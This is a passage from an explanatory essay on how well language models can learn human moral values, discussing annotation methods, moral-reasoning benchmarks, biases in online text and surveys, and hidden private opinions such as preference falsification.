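
−[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)],

which is smallest when *q* = *p*. A model can therefore learn shares from individual votes, even if only a few people vote on each act. Checking its prediction for one particular act takes many more votes. With five annotators, the observed share for a 60–40 act has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and getting that down to 5 points takes about 96 annotators. This approach assumes that the annotators resemble the population and that a dissenting vote reflects a real opinion, not a careless click.

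The predicted share of people who accept an act doesn't identify who disagrees. A share of 60% could mean that six people in ten always accept the act, or that everyone wavers and accepts it six times in ten. Some researchers therefore train a model to predict each annotator's answers separately. This requires many answers from each person, and it works only if those answers are consistent enough to predict later ones.

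With such a model, developers can also choose whose judgments count. In a method called jury learning, they specify the makeup of a jury, and the model predicts how those jurors would vote. Suppose an act harms a tenth of the population, and 15% of those people accept it, while 65% of everyone else does. Overall acceptance is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 65% = 60%, so the majority label is "acceptable". On a jury drawn half from each group, acceptance falls to 40% and the label becomes "unacceptable". There is a good moral argument for giving extra weight to the people an act harms, but developers can't derive it from annotations, however many they collect.

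All three methods preserve information that a majority label discards, but they still start from what annotators are willing to say. For the company's signed survey, a perfect model of shares would predict 85% and a perfect model of annotators would identify the 85 employees, but neither would show that 30 of them answered with the personnel department in mind.

### Right answers for the right reasons

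In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model might perform well because its training data included the standard test questions and commentary on them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates the surface form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

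UAB Reporter (2026), the news outlet of the university where Haas's co-author Joshua May teaches, describes the tests they propose:

- **New cases.** Evaluators should write questions that models have not met in training and that are designed to defeat guessing at the expected answer. One example involves artificial insemination and a tangled family tree.
- **New wordings.** Evaluators should repeat a case in different words and formats. In one earlier experiment, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to pick an option or write a brief reply.
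- **Changed details.** Evaluators should alter one feature at a time. Lying to a spouse becomes more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not if it happens on a Tuesday.

Haas and colleagues do not think a clever test can deal with differences between cultures, and they suggest an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

The need for rewording is well established. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". A model whose verdict depends on an option's label has not reliably learned people's values in any of the five senses.

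Testing with changed details is harder than the Tuesday example suggests, because someone has to decide which details are morally relevant. Everyone can agree that the day of the week isn't, but people disagree about whether it matters that a burglar is the witness's brother. Some think loyalty counts, and others think a witness should ignore it. An evaluator who treats the relationship as irrelevant makes the same kind of moral judgment as a crowd worker labeling the case, but makes it earlier, when designing the test.

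### Finding what matters in a story

Kilov and colleagues tested whether models can pick out the relevant details themselves. Writers of moral test cases usually do this for the models by leaving out irrelevant details and using words like "steal" or "betray". Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then grading the last 1%.

In the first of two experiments, six models and a group of ordinary people answered questions about 12 published stories. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. 590 judges compared pairs of answers without knowing that some came from models. Four of the six models did significantly better than people at identifying the relevant features, and no model did significantly worse than people on any measure.

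For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 unpublished stories with the loaded language removed and the relevant features mixed in with irrelevant detail. They also added answers from professional philosophers. This time three models did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant features, and the other three did about as well.

The size of the change is easier to see as a win rate. Kilov and colleagues estimated a score *β* for each model relative to people. In a direct comparison, judges prefer the model's answer with probability

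1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*)).

GPT-4o had the best result in the first experiment, 0.33, which means judges preferred its answers to the human ones about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the worst result in the second, −0.35, which means judges preferred its answers about 41% of the time. These are modest differences over a dozen stories, and the human answers had an advantage because the researchers chose the best of several for each story. The second experiment also had different judges, who were mostly British instead of North American.

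Philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any of the measures. Either philosophical training doesn't help with everyday cases, or it does and the judges, who were not philosophers, couldn't recognize the improvement. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it treats whichever answer the judges preferred as the better one. It uses a majority preference between analyses of an act in place of a majority label on the act.

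Members of the same laboratory have since reached a more optimistic conclusion. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had eight newer models list the relevant features of 1,000 generated stories, first as written and then with irrelevant details, emotional anecdotes or unrelated chat histories added. The number of features listed often changed, but their meaning stayed much the same. Seth Lazar, who worked on both studies, now regards the earlier set of 12 stories as too small. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar also reports that the added material badly disrupted a very small model's performance, which suggests that the new test can detect failure.

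This method is attractive mainly because it needs no human labels for the cluttered stories. But a model that always missed the same consideration would pass, so the researchers need some other reason to think that the first list was right. They rely on earlier comparisons with people for this, so the method still depends indirectly on human judgments.

A stable list of features also doesn't guarantee a stable verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional anecdotes before moral questions, including 500 from Delphi's Norm Bank. On the Norm Bank questions, unpleasant anecdotes, such as one about a foul smell, made a small Qwen model over 20 percentage points more likely to call an act wrong. The effects on GPT-4.1, a much larger model, were not statistically significant. Unstable verdicts may therefore be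 mostly a weakness of small models, though four models are too few to establish that.

### When a value and a writing style coincide

A single set of correct answers can fit several rules, and a model has to generalize from one of them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests which rule a model uses. The model first sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user between two AI assistants. In every choice, a moral value is paired with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. Then the pairings switch, and the model must predict whether the user will choose the assistant that avoids harm but writes informally or the one that promotes justice but writes formally.

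The researchers took the values from two established lists, one of moral duties and one of basic human values. They kept the superficial features that crowd workers rated as shallow, widely applicable and not obviously better one way than the other. In a check on 200 pairs of options, people who knew which value a user preferred correctly predicted the user's choice 91% of the time.

Nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, followed the value in 30% of predictions. Each model scored below the 50% that guessing would give, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to generalize from the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

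The 30% is less clearly a failure than it appears. During the first phase, the value and the superficial feature predict every choice equally well. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the examples = odds before × P(choices | value)/P(choices | feature),

and the last ratio is exactly 1. The examples give no evidence either way, so the answer depends on what the model assumed beforehand. That fits the finding that 40 examples helped no more than 5. A person might also guess that someone who had chosen formal writing 40 times cared about formal writing. The researchers never gave people this version of the task, so there is no human rate to compare.

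The result with explicit instructions is more worrying because those instructions specify which kind of rule the user wants. The models did well when the researchers told them which value each option represented, so they seem to have trouble working out the value from the choices. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the main experiment did not let them reason before answering, so the low rate may not hold for current models.

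The design shows that a dataset can distinguish one target from another only if it includes cases where they conflict. Suppose a model initially assigns a 30% probability to the user caring about the value, and users follow their real preference nine times in ten. If the user follows the value in one choice where it conflicts with the style, the odds increase ninefold and the probability rises to 79%. Any number of choices where the two coincide would leave it at 30%. Similarly, a few hundred labels on cases where stated opinion and private attitude differ could provide more information about a model than a million where they agree.

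### Do expert rubrics escape the problem?

*MOREBENCH* (2025) grades a model's reasoning rather than whether its verdict is correct. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for its 1,000 dilemmas. One criterion might be whether a response considers the patients affected by a mental health app. Each criterion has a weight from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful. A response's score is the total weight of the good points it makes and the bad ones it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, ignoring minus signs. If it makes a point worth 3, misses one worth 2 and avoids an error weighted −3, it scores (3 + 3)/8, or 75%.

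A language model graded the reasoning that 14 models produced before their final answers. On average, the 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about logically weighing considerations against one another. The scores were almost unrelated to the same models' results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

The rubrics avoid the worst feature of a majority label, because a response can score well whichever side it takes. To check this, the creators had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that could easily be chance. Since good 500-word arguments by experts got only about half marks, a middling score for a model is weak evidence of poor reasoning.

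Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that many of the criteria are too specific. The experts' instructions said that a criterion should describe what most good responses would include. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against that rule and proposed changes, which a second model reviewed. After this review, 44% of the criteria were rewritten, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. When models wrote rubrics themselves, the best captured 89% of what the experts' rubrics contained.

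Some of that rise is inevitable because broader criteria are easier to meet. The revised benchmark is also a poor measure of differences in ability. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that can run on a laptop, scores 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scores 89.9, though they were almost level before the revision too. Editing the wording can move a result by 18 points, so the results depend heavily on wording.

Expert rubrics partly avoid the problems with majority labels, because they record reasons instead of a verdict and leave room for more than one conclusion. They also change whose labels count. One expert decides that a consideration is "critically important", and a second expert and the research team review that decision. About 72% of the experts lived in the United States or Britain, and 74% were men. Their training might make them better at judging what matters, but the judges in Kilov and colleagues' experiment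 saw no such advantage. If models wrote the rubrics, the same authority would pass to whoever trained the models.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes doing without outside judgments altogether and measuring competence by the structure of a model's own judgments, before anyone decides what it should value. Lazar is right that nobody can safely rely on an agent whose judgments don't fit together, but consistency cannot identify the target. Ruth's two final views on lying were each consistent, and they gave opposite answers about the dying man.

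An expert's list of considerations is closer to reflectively endorsed values than a crowd worker's verdict is, because it contains what people would reflect on. But a rubric does not record how people would revise their judgments in light of those considerations, as they do in a process like reflective equilibrium. A model asked about the padded expense claims could earn full marks for mentioning that the firm dismisses first offenders and that the money comes out of everyone's bonus, even if it could not predict that the first point changes the minds of 10 employees and the second changes the minds of 25.

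## Whose opinions written text records

Researchers recruit the annotators and experts who label test cases, but not the people who write a model's pretraining text. Some of these people write far more than others. Even if they were all sincere, their collected writing could misrepresent what the population thinks.

### Who writes, and how much

Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel argued in a 2024 paper that norms on social media tend to be more extreme than norms offline (abstract in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users*). In an article quoted in Birchtree's *It's just a slice*, Van Bavel says that 10% of users produce roughly 97% of political tweets. A University of Bath blog post, *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026), says that the top 10% produce over 90% of online political content. Knowt's *Funhouse Mirror Factory*, a set of study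 notes on the 2024 paper, says that 3% of active accounts are toxic and produce 33% of all content, though some of that content may not be hostile.

If 10% of users write 97% of the tweets, they each write on average about 290 times as much as the other users. If 70% of these heavy users and 40% of the others favor a policy, then 43% of all users favor it, but about 69% of the tweets come from its supporters.

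A training corpus samples documents rather than people, so it gives prolific authors more weight. *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations* reports that over 65% of the accounts researchers found by sampling tweets had posted more than 100 political tweets, compared with 12% or less of the accounts in groups they assembled in other ways. Book and newspaper authors are selected differently, but they are also far outnumbered by their readers.

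Some people stay silent for reasons that have little to do with what they believe. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) placed 520 American Reddit users in six private forums and gave them 20 political issues to discuss over four weeks. Of these, 331 people wrote 5,819 comments and the other 189 wrote nothing. People who found the discussions toxic or disrespectful were more likely to stay silent, but among those who commented, people with the same impressions wrote more. Men and people who thought the group's views were far from their own also wrote more. Paying participants $2 for each day they commented made participation somewhat more equal, but reminders to be civil had no detectable effect.

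### What gets kept and what goes unsaid

Readers also influence whose opinions get recorded. Oswald and colleagues found that people whose comments received upvotes tended to comment more afterward. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) argues that votes on r/relationship_advice, a large Reddit forum, favor blunt, confident advice and push ambivalent replies out of sight. Developers discard more text when they build a corpus, including duplicates and pages their filters rate as poor.

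People also leave out what they expect everyone to know, which makes the frequency of things in text differ from their frequency in life. This is called reporting bias. If event *i* happens *n*ᵢ times and people write about a fraction *w*ᵢ of the cases, its share of the record is

*n*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / Σ *n*ⱼ*w*ⱼ.

Suppose that 9,990 of 10,000 customers pay for their shopping and 10 steal. If people write down half of the thefts but only one payment in 10,000, the record will contain five thefts and about one payment.

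A model that estimated how common theft is by counting these reports would conclude that most customers steal. But the reports also mention angry shopkeepers and arrests, so a model can infer that theft is unusual and that people disapprove of it. Reporting bias is therefore probably worse for descriptive norms than for injunctive ones. Reporting bias can also hide the conditions on which a judgment depends. Van Nuenen points out that the forum's advice to leave a controlling partner assumes that the person has money and somewhere to go. Commenters treat this as too obvious to argue for, so a model could learn the advice without learning when it applies.

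### Putting survey questions to a model

Researchers can check written text against opinion surveys, because pollsters try to reach a representative sample, including people who never post anything. But surveys also record stated opinions, and some respondents misstate their views.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans. For each question, they recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer. They compared this distribution with the answers of all respondents and of 60 demographic groups.

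Most of the questions have ordered answers, so they measured how far probability would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. With *N* answers, and with *F*(*i*) and *G*(*i*) as the shares of people and of the model's probability at or below answer *i*, this Wasserstein distance is

*W* = Σ |*F*(*i*) − *G*(*i*)|,

and the alignment score is 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1). If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

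On most topics, the models' opinions were about as far from the American public's as Democrats' and Republicans' are from each other on climate change. Training on human feedback generally widened the distance and moved the models toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. OpenAI's davinci, which had only been pretrained, matched very conservative and very liberal Americans about equally well (0.77 for both). The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 matched both groups less well, especially the very conservative (0.66, against 0.71 for the very liberal). It also gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's.

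These scores depend on both what a model has learned about opinion and how it spreads its answers. If people divide 60 to 40 on a question, a model that has learned nothing about their views and answers 50 to 50 is off by 10 percentage points, while a model that has learned the majority view and always gives it is off by 40.

### Knowing a group's opinions without voicing them

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, separated the two by asking for the same information in three ways:

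- They read the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers, as Santurkar and colleagues had done.
- They asked the model to write a sequence of 30 answers from the group.
- They asked it to state what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

The error measure was total variation, the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. GPT-4's error was 0.55 with the first method, 0.28 with the second and 0.23 with the third. Spreading the answers evenly would have given 0.36. GPT-4 therefore did worse than an even spread with the first method and better with the other two, so part of the mismatch found in 2023 may have come from the method.

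Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar gap in GPT-4o. When they told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 trials, although it could describe the intended distribution correctly. On 100 Pew questions, the error was 0.46 when they had it answer each question as 100 different people and pooled the answers, and 0.22 when they asked it for the percentages directly. In a smaller test, they asked the same imaginary person the same question 50 times, and the answer never changed for 57% of the person-question pairs.

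A prompt such as "answer as a 40-year-old Republican" asks for one person's answer. If 60% of such people would say yes, yes is the best single guess about each of them, and a model that always gives its best guess will report 100%. Rewards in post-training can encourage this. Suppose that a model says yes with probability *q*, a share *p* of people would say yes, and the model earns a reward of 1 for matching a randomly chosen person. Its expected reward is

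*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Whenever *p* is above one half, this is highest at *q* = 1, so the model does best by never voicing the minority view.

Jang and colleagues also blame rewards for giving a single answer, and their comparisons point to post-training as a cause. In OLMo 2, whose developers released the model from every training stage, the average error on artificial distributions rose from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after the three stages of post-training. But a Mistral model whose post-training reportedly used no human-feedback rewards also got worse, so rewards don't fully explain the decline. The pretrained models were also unreliable.

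*BehaviorBench (2026)* reports that most general-purpose models are better at describing a population than at simulating it, but models trained specifically on human behavior tend to show the reverse. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating people and last at stating population percentages.

An error of 0.22 is still large. On the questions where Meister and colleagues also tested people, GPT-4's stated percentages had an error of 0.20 and people's guesses had an error of 0.25. People's guesses are not a demanding standard, since people are known to misjudge the other party's views. A model may also answer well because it memorized the published poll, a possibility that *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses (2026)* raises about its own results. A memorized answer would reveal little about whether ordinary writing shows what people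 think.

### Advice from a forum and advice from models

Surveys offer a fixed list of answers, but people usually ask models open questions. Van Nuenen gave four inexpensive models 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice and compared their replies with the highest-voted suitable comment on each post. One measure was the number of words about leaving a partner, such as "divorce" and "walk away", as a share of all words about leaving or staying.

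| | All posts | 153 posts where commenters agreed most on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Top-voted comments | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The models used terms like "red flag" and "gaslighting" about as often as the commenters did, but they were much less likely to tell the person to act. Failing to recognize harm does not explain this, because the gap remained (0.39 for the models against 0.64 for the commenters) on the 891 posts where all four models classified the problem as some kind of harm.

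Van Nuenen emphasizes that the gap is widest where the community agrees most, and infers that there is a limit to how directive the models will be. The results only partly support this inference. The 153 posts were chosen because their commenters favored leaving, which was bound to raise the human figure. The models' average also rose, from 0.30 to 0.46, and was slightly more than half the human figure in both cases. The models therefore responded to the clearer cases, though they remained far more cautious than the commenters.

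When van Nuenen asked the models to reply as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in advice to leave shrank by 38%. This suggests the models had learned more about the forum's style than their ordinary replies showed. But the same instruction widened another gap by 77%, because the models offered even more sympathy relative to permission to act.

Post-training is a plausible cause of this caution, but the experiment cannot isolate its effect because it included no models that had only been pretrained. The forum is also not a neutral standard. Votes determine its top comments, and the commenters hear only one side of a story and don't have to live with the result. A model whose advice differs from theirs may be closer to what most people would advise, or farther away.

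### Which groups the answers resemble

Even a good estimate of public opinion may fit some groups better than others. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models with 100 American annotators on 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry 101. The models and annotators estimated how many people would agree with each rule, on a five-step scale from under 1% to over 90%. For each model, the researchers then identified the demographic groups whose most common answers were closest to the model's.

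Nine of the 11 models were closest to people aged 18 to 29. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 and the other three to people in the lowest income band, so the models did not consistently match higher earners. All 11 were closest to people who had never married and had no children.

These estimates are beliefs about what other people think, so the match suggests only that the models' estimates of others' opinions resemble those of young, single Americans. Some of the groups must also be small, since there were only 100 annotators. The format of the prompt greatly affected accuracy. On rules drawn from online confessions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error was 1.73 steps with a plain prompt and 0.61 steps when the options were in a table.

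The accuracy of simulated answers also differs between groups outside the United States. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling (2026)* cites an earlier study of Singapore in which simulated answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

### Training on survey answers

Developers can correct some of these errors by training on surveys directly. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four models to predict how 22 groups of Americans had answered 3,229 Pew questions, then tested them on questions from other polls. The average Wasserstein distance between predicted and actual answers fell from 0.138 to 0.094 for Llama-3-70B, and from 0.173 to 0.106 for the much smaller Llama-2-7B. An even spread of answers would have given a distance of 0.178,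 and a fresh sample of people 0.031.

The smaller model improved about as much for age groups as for other groups, even though its training data did not group people by age. For the three models tested with less data, a quarter of the training set produced 72% to 78% of the total improvement. Both results suggest that the training partly taught the models to express what they had already learned from text.

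Later experiments found gains in small models too. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, reduced the average distance for a one-billion-parameter model from 0.22 to 0.13 on unseen questions. But training on answers from the game show *Family Feud* damaged the same model's creative abilities. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that about 3,000 examples were enough to bring the variety of four models' answers to within 10% of the human level on three surveys.

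A model can match the percentages on every question and still misrepresent which opinions people hold together. Suppose half of a population favors both of two policies and the other half opposes both. A model that answers each question with an independent coin flip will get both percentages right, but half of its simulated people will favor one policy and oppose the other, which nobody in the population does.

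In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) tested for this problem with 100 questions from the World Values Survey. They measured how far real respondents were from the most similar simulated one, focusing on the people the simulation covered worst, and divided the result by the same measure taken between real respondents. A score of 1 means the simulated people are as good as another human sample, and higher scores are worse. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer independently from the human percentages scored 1.16, and a statistical method that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04. Both methods had the advantage of using the real respondents' data. But when the researchers corrected the models' percentages to match the human ones, the models still scored 1.13 to 1.15, and no version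 of GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro that they tried did better than the method that reproduced correlations.

This matters for reflectively endorsed values because reflection starts from one person's combination of views. Ruth revised her opinions about some lies because they conflicted with her opinions about others. A model that had only the percentage of people who accept each lie could not identify which conflicts she would have to resolve.

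## Private attitudes that people do not write down

People sometimes keep quiet or say things they don't believe, so their writing could misrepresent what they think even if everyone wrote equally often. In the invented company's signed survey, 30 employees did this.

### Why people misstate their views

The economist Timur Kuran developed a theory of preference falsification to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) recounts that a CIA study judged Iran to be an island of stability 16 months before the monarchy fell. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, publicly insisted that the Shah was about to fall, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive.

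The theory has five steps.

1. Each person has a private preference, which is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which is the position they express.
2. One person's public support hardly affects who governs, so people deciding what to say consider only the personal consequences.
3. Taking a side brings rewards such as company and protection, and these grow with the number of people already on that side.
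4. Misrepresenting oneself is unpleasant, and more so the farther the public preference is from the private one.
5. People therefore join the opposition only when they expect enough others to join. Those who dislike the government most need the least company, and each person who joins makes it easier for the next.

A simplified version shows how this can conceal a majority. Let *x* be a person's private preference, from 0 for the government's program to 1 for the opposition's, and let *S* be the share of people they expect to oppose the government publicly. Suppose that the reward for joining a side equals its share of supporters, and the reward for honesty equals 1 minus the distance between the two preferences. Opposing the government is then worth *S* + *x*, and supporting it is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*). A person opposes it publicly if

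*x* > 1 − *S*.

Suppose 70% of a country's people have an *x* of 0.7 and the rest have an *x* of 0.1. If everyone expects no opposition, nobody opposes the government, and its support looks unanimous. If some event convinces people that more than 30% will oppose it, the whole 70% will. The others keep supporting it publicly, since they would oppose it only if they expected more than 90% of people to. Both situations are stable, and private preferences are the same in each. Someone who read only public statements would find no opposition before the event and 70% after it.

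Kuran chose revolutions that had surprised people, and nobody had measured private preferences beforehand, so these cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. Later researchers have asked people for their own views and their guesses about what others think, which gives more direct evidence of hidden majorities.

### When most people misjudge most others

Pluralistic ignorance can follow when people hide their views from one another, and drinking on American campuses is a well-known example. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) summarizes a 1993 study in which Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked students how comfortable they were with campus drinking. Students rated themselves as less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends. In an earlier study, Perkins and Berkowitz had students choose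 among five statements about drinking. Fewer than 20% chose one of the two most permissive statements as their own view, but over 60% chose one of them as the general attitude on campus.

These mistakes can also change private attitudes, so the attitudes behind what people say are not always fixed. Over time, the men in Prentice and Miller's research moved toward the position they wrongly attributed to the average student.

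Schroeder and Prentice tried to correct that impression among 452 first-year students at Princeton. Some groups discussed the evidence that students misjudge one another, and others discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, students who had discussed the misjudgments reported drinking significantly less than the others.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found a similar pattern in Saudi Arabia, where few married women worked outside the home. They anonymously surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 neighbors, and 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a reward for accuracy. About three-quarters guessed too low, even though the average participant knew half of the others. In a national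 online survey of about 1,500 men, 82% agreed and 92% underestimated the true share.

The researchers told half of the Riyadh men the true count for their session. They then offered the men a choice between a gift card and signing up their wives for a job-matching service. The service was chosen by 32% of the informed men and 23% of the uninformed men. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the uninformed men. The study was too small to detect a change in how many wives had such jobs.

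### How to count a hidden opinion

Some of these men might have given the answer they thought researchers wanted, even anonymously. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a list experiment with half of the national sample. In this method, researchers randomly divide people into two groups and show both the same list of policy positions, except that one group's list has an extra item, here the statement about women working. People report how many positions they support, but not which ones. If the average count were 2.1 for the short list and 2.9 for the long one, the difference of 0.8 would mean 80% support the extra item, although nobody could tell which individuals do.

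*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) explains that the method works only if people count truthfully and the extra item does not change their answers to the other items. The method also fails to hide the views of anyone who supports every position on the list, because a full count reveals their answer to each.

The list experiment put support for women working at 80%, compared with 82% when the researchers asked directly, so there was no sign that men were concealing opposition. The method is imprecise, however. If about 750 men were split evenly between the two lists and their counts had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error would be

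√(1/375 + 1/375) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. A modest amount of concealment could easily go unnoticed.

The men seem to have been fairly honest with the researchers, so their false impression of one another must have come from somewhere else. Bursztyn and colleagues found that many men rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and that these men misjudged others' views far more than men who discussed it often. A majority opinion can apparently stay hidden without much lying, because few people bring the subject up.

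The result may depend on the question asked. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduces the underestimation but finds a markedly different pattern on three questions about how women's work affects the family.

Chupilkin ran list experiments on language models. When he asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly, it rejected the statement that torture can sometimes be justified, but its counts of how many statements it agreed with in a list implied some agreement with that one. These results are evidence about the model's answers, not about what people privately think.

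### Speech that does not report an attitude

People also say many things that nobody takes as a report of what they think. A guest who tells the host that dinner was wonderful is being polite, and both know that guests also say this after bad dinners. A party member who joins a standing ovation is showing loyalty. Someone who posts a furious reply to a politician may mainly want friends to see which side they are on, though the anger can also be real. Such speech is performative, meaning its purpose is to do something, such as thank a host or support an ally, rather than describe an attitude.

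A model can probably learn to discount politeness well. If guests praise good and bad dinners equally often, their praise is no evidence of how good the food was, and novels and advice columns often show guests complaining on the way home. Outrage and loyalty are harder to interpret because sincere and insincere speakers use the same words and seldom reveal later whether they meant them. Khomeini's confident public statements, for example, would read the same if he had never had doubts.

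### Two populations with the same record

Concealment is a bigger problem because it may leave no recognizable trace in what people say in public. Suppose that 70% of a population of 1,000 privately support a reform, but only a fifth of these supporters speak because they fear criticism, while four fifths of the opponents speak. Then 140 supporters and 240 opponents speak, so 37% of the voiced views are supportive.

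In a second population, only 37% support the reform and nobody is afraid to state their view. If 38% of each side speak, about 140 people voice support and 240 voice opposition, the same as in the first population. These statements alone would not be enough for a model to distinguish the two populations, and more of them would not help.

In general, if a share *p* of people support the reform, and supporters and opponents speak at rates *s* and *o*, the share *v* of voiced views that are supportive satisfies

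*v*/(1 − *v*) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (*s*/*o*).

The record contains only *v*, so *p* could have almost any value if the speaking rates are unknown. Each of the following combinations produces the same 37%.

| Private support for the reform | How often supporters speak, compared with opponents |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 times as often |
| 37% | Equally often |
| 50% | A little over half as often |
| 70% | A quarter as often |
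| 90% | About a fifteenth as often |

Counting each author once would correct for people who post constantly, but not for the effect of people's opinions on whether they speak at all. The example also assumes that everyone who speaks is sincere. If some supporters claimed to oppose the reform, the number who did so would be another unknown.

### Diaries, anonymous posts and research

Besides public statements, a model's training text includes diaries, anonymous posts, confessions made years later and studies of what people conceal. Some of this text can distinguish the two populations.

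Suppose that three fifths of the reform's supporters speak on an anonymous forum, while four fifths of the opponents still do. There are now 420 supportive voices and 240 opposing ones, so the supportive share rises to 64%. In the population without concealment, the share would stay at 37% even with anonymity. A model trained on both sources could infer that supporters hold back in public, but only if the same kinds of people write in both places, since a forum that disproportionately attracted supporters would produce the same rise.

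Even a reliable comparison would not reveal the full 70%, because the model would have no measure of how much fear anonymity had removed. If supporters are no more talkative than opponents on the forum, private support is at least 64%, a useful lower bound that is much closer to the truth than 37%.

Diaries can be more candid because the writer may expect no readers, but few people keep them and fewer publish them. Later confessions can be unreliable because the pressure may have reversed by then. Kuran notes that many of the Shah's supporters moved to Khomeini's camp as the Shah seemed likely to lose. His theory implies that some did so while still preferring the Shah. If they later wrote that they had always opposed him, they would be misstating their views again.

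Secret ballots come closest to Kuran's definition of a private preference, and newspapers publish the results. If 70% voted for a reform in a referendum with high turnout, a model could infer from the published result that most people privately supported it. Research on private attitudes, where it exists, can also provide this information. The study by Bursztyn and colleagues, for example, gives a model a good estimate of what young married Saudi men thought in 2018 about women working.

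Such findings are harder to extend to new subjects. American students thought their peers were more permissive than they really were, while Saudi men thought their peers were less permissive than they really were. Both groups overestimated support for the norm they saw around them, which suggests which way to correct publicly stated opinion on another subject, but not by how much. Models are therefore most likely to misjudge attitudes that people hardly discuss, even anonymously, and that no one has studied or put to a vote.

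### Predicting what people believe about others

In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) tested whether models can estimate how far people misjudge one another, using a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries. Respondents said whether they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, and estimated what share of others in their country would do so. On average, they underestimated others' willingness by about 29 percentage points.

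Four models estimated the average guess in each country, a second-order belief. The fullest version of the prompt gave the country's name, facts about its population, economy and climate, and the share of people who had said they were willing to pay. Subtracting a model's estimate from that share gives a predicted gap. The predicted gaps correlated with the real ones at 0.77 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best model, and at 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

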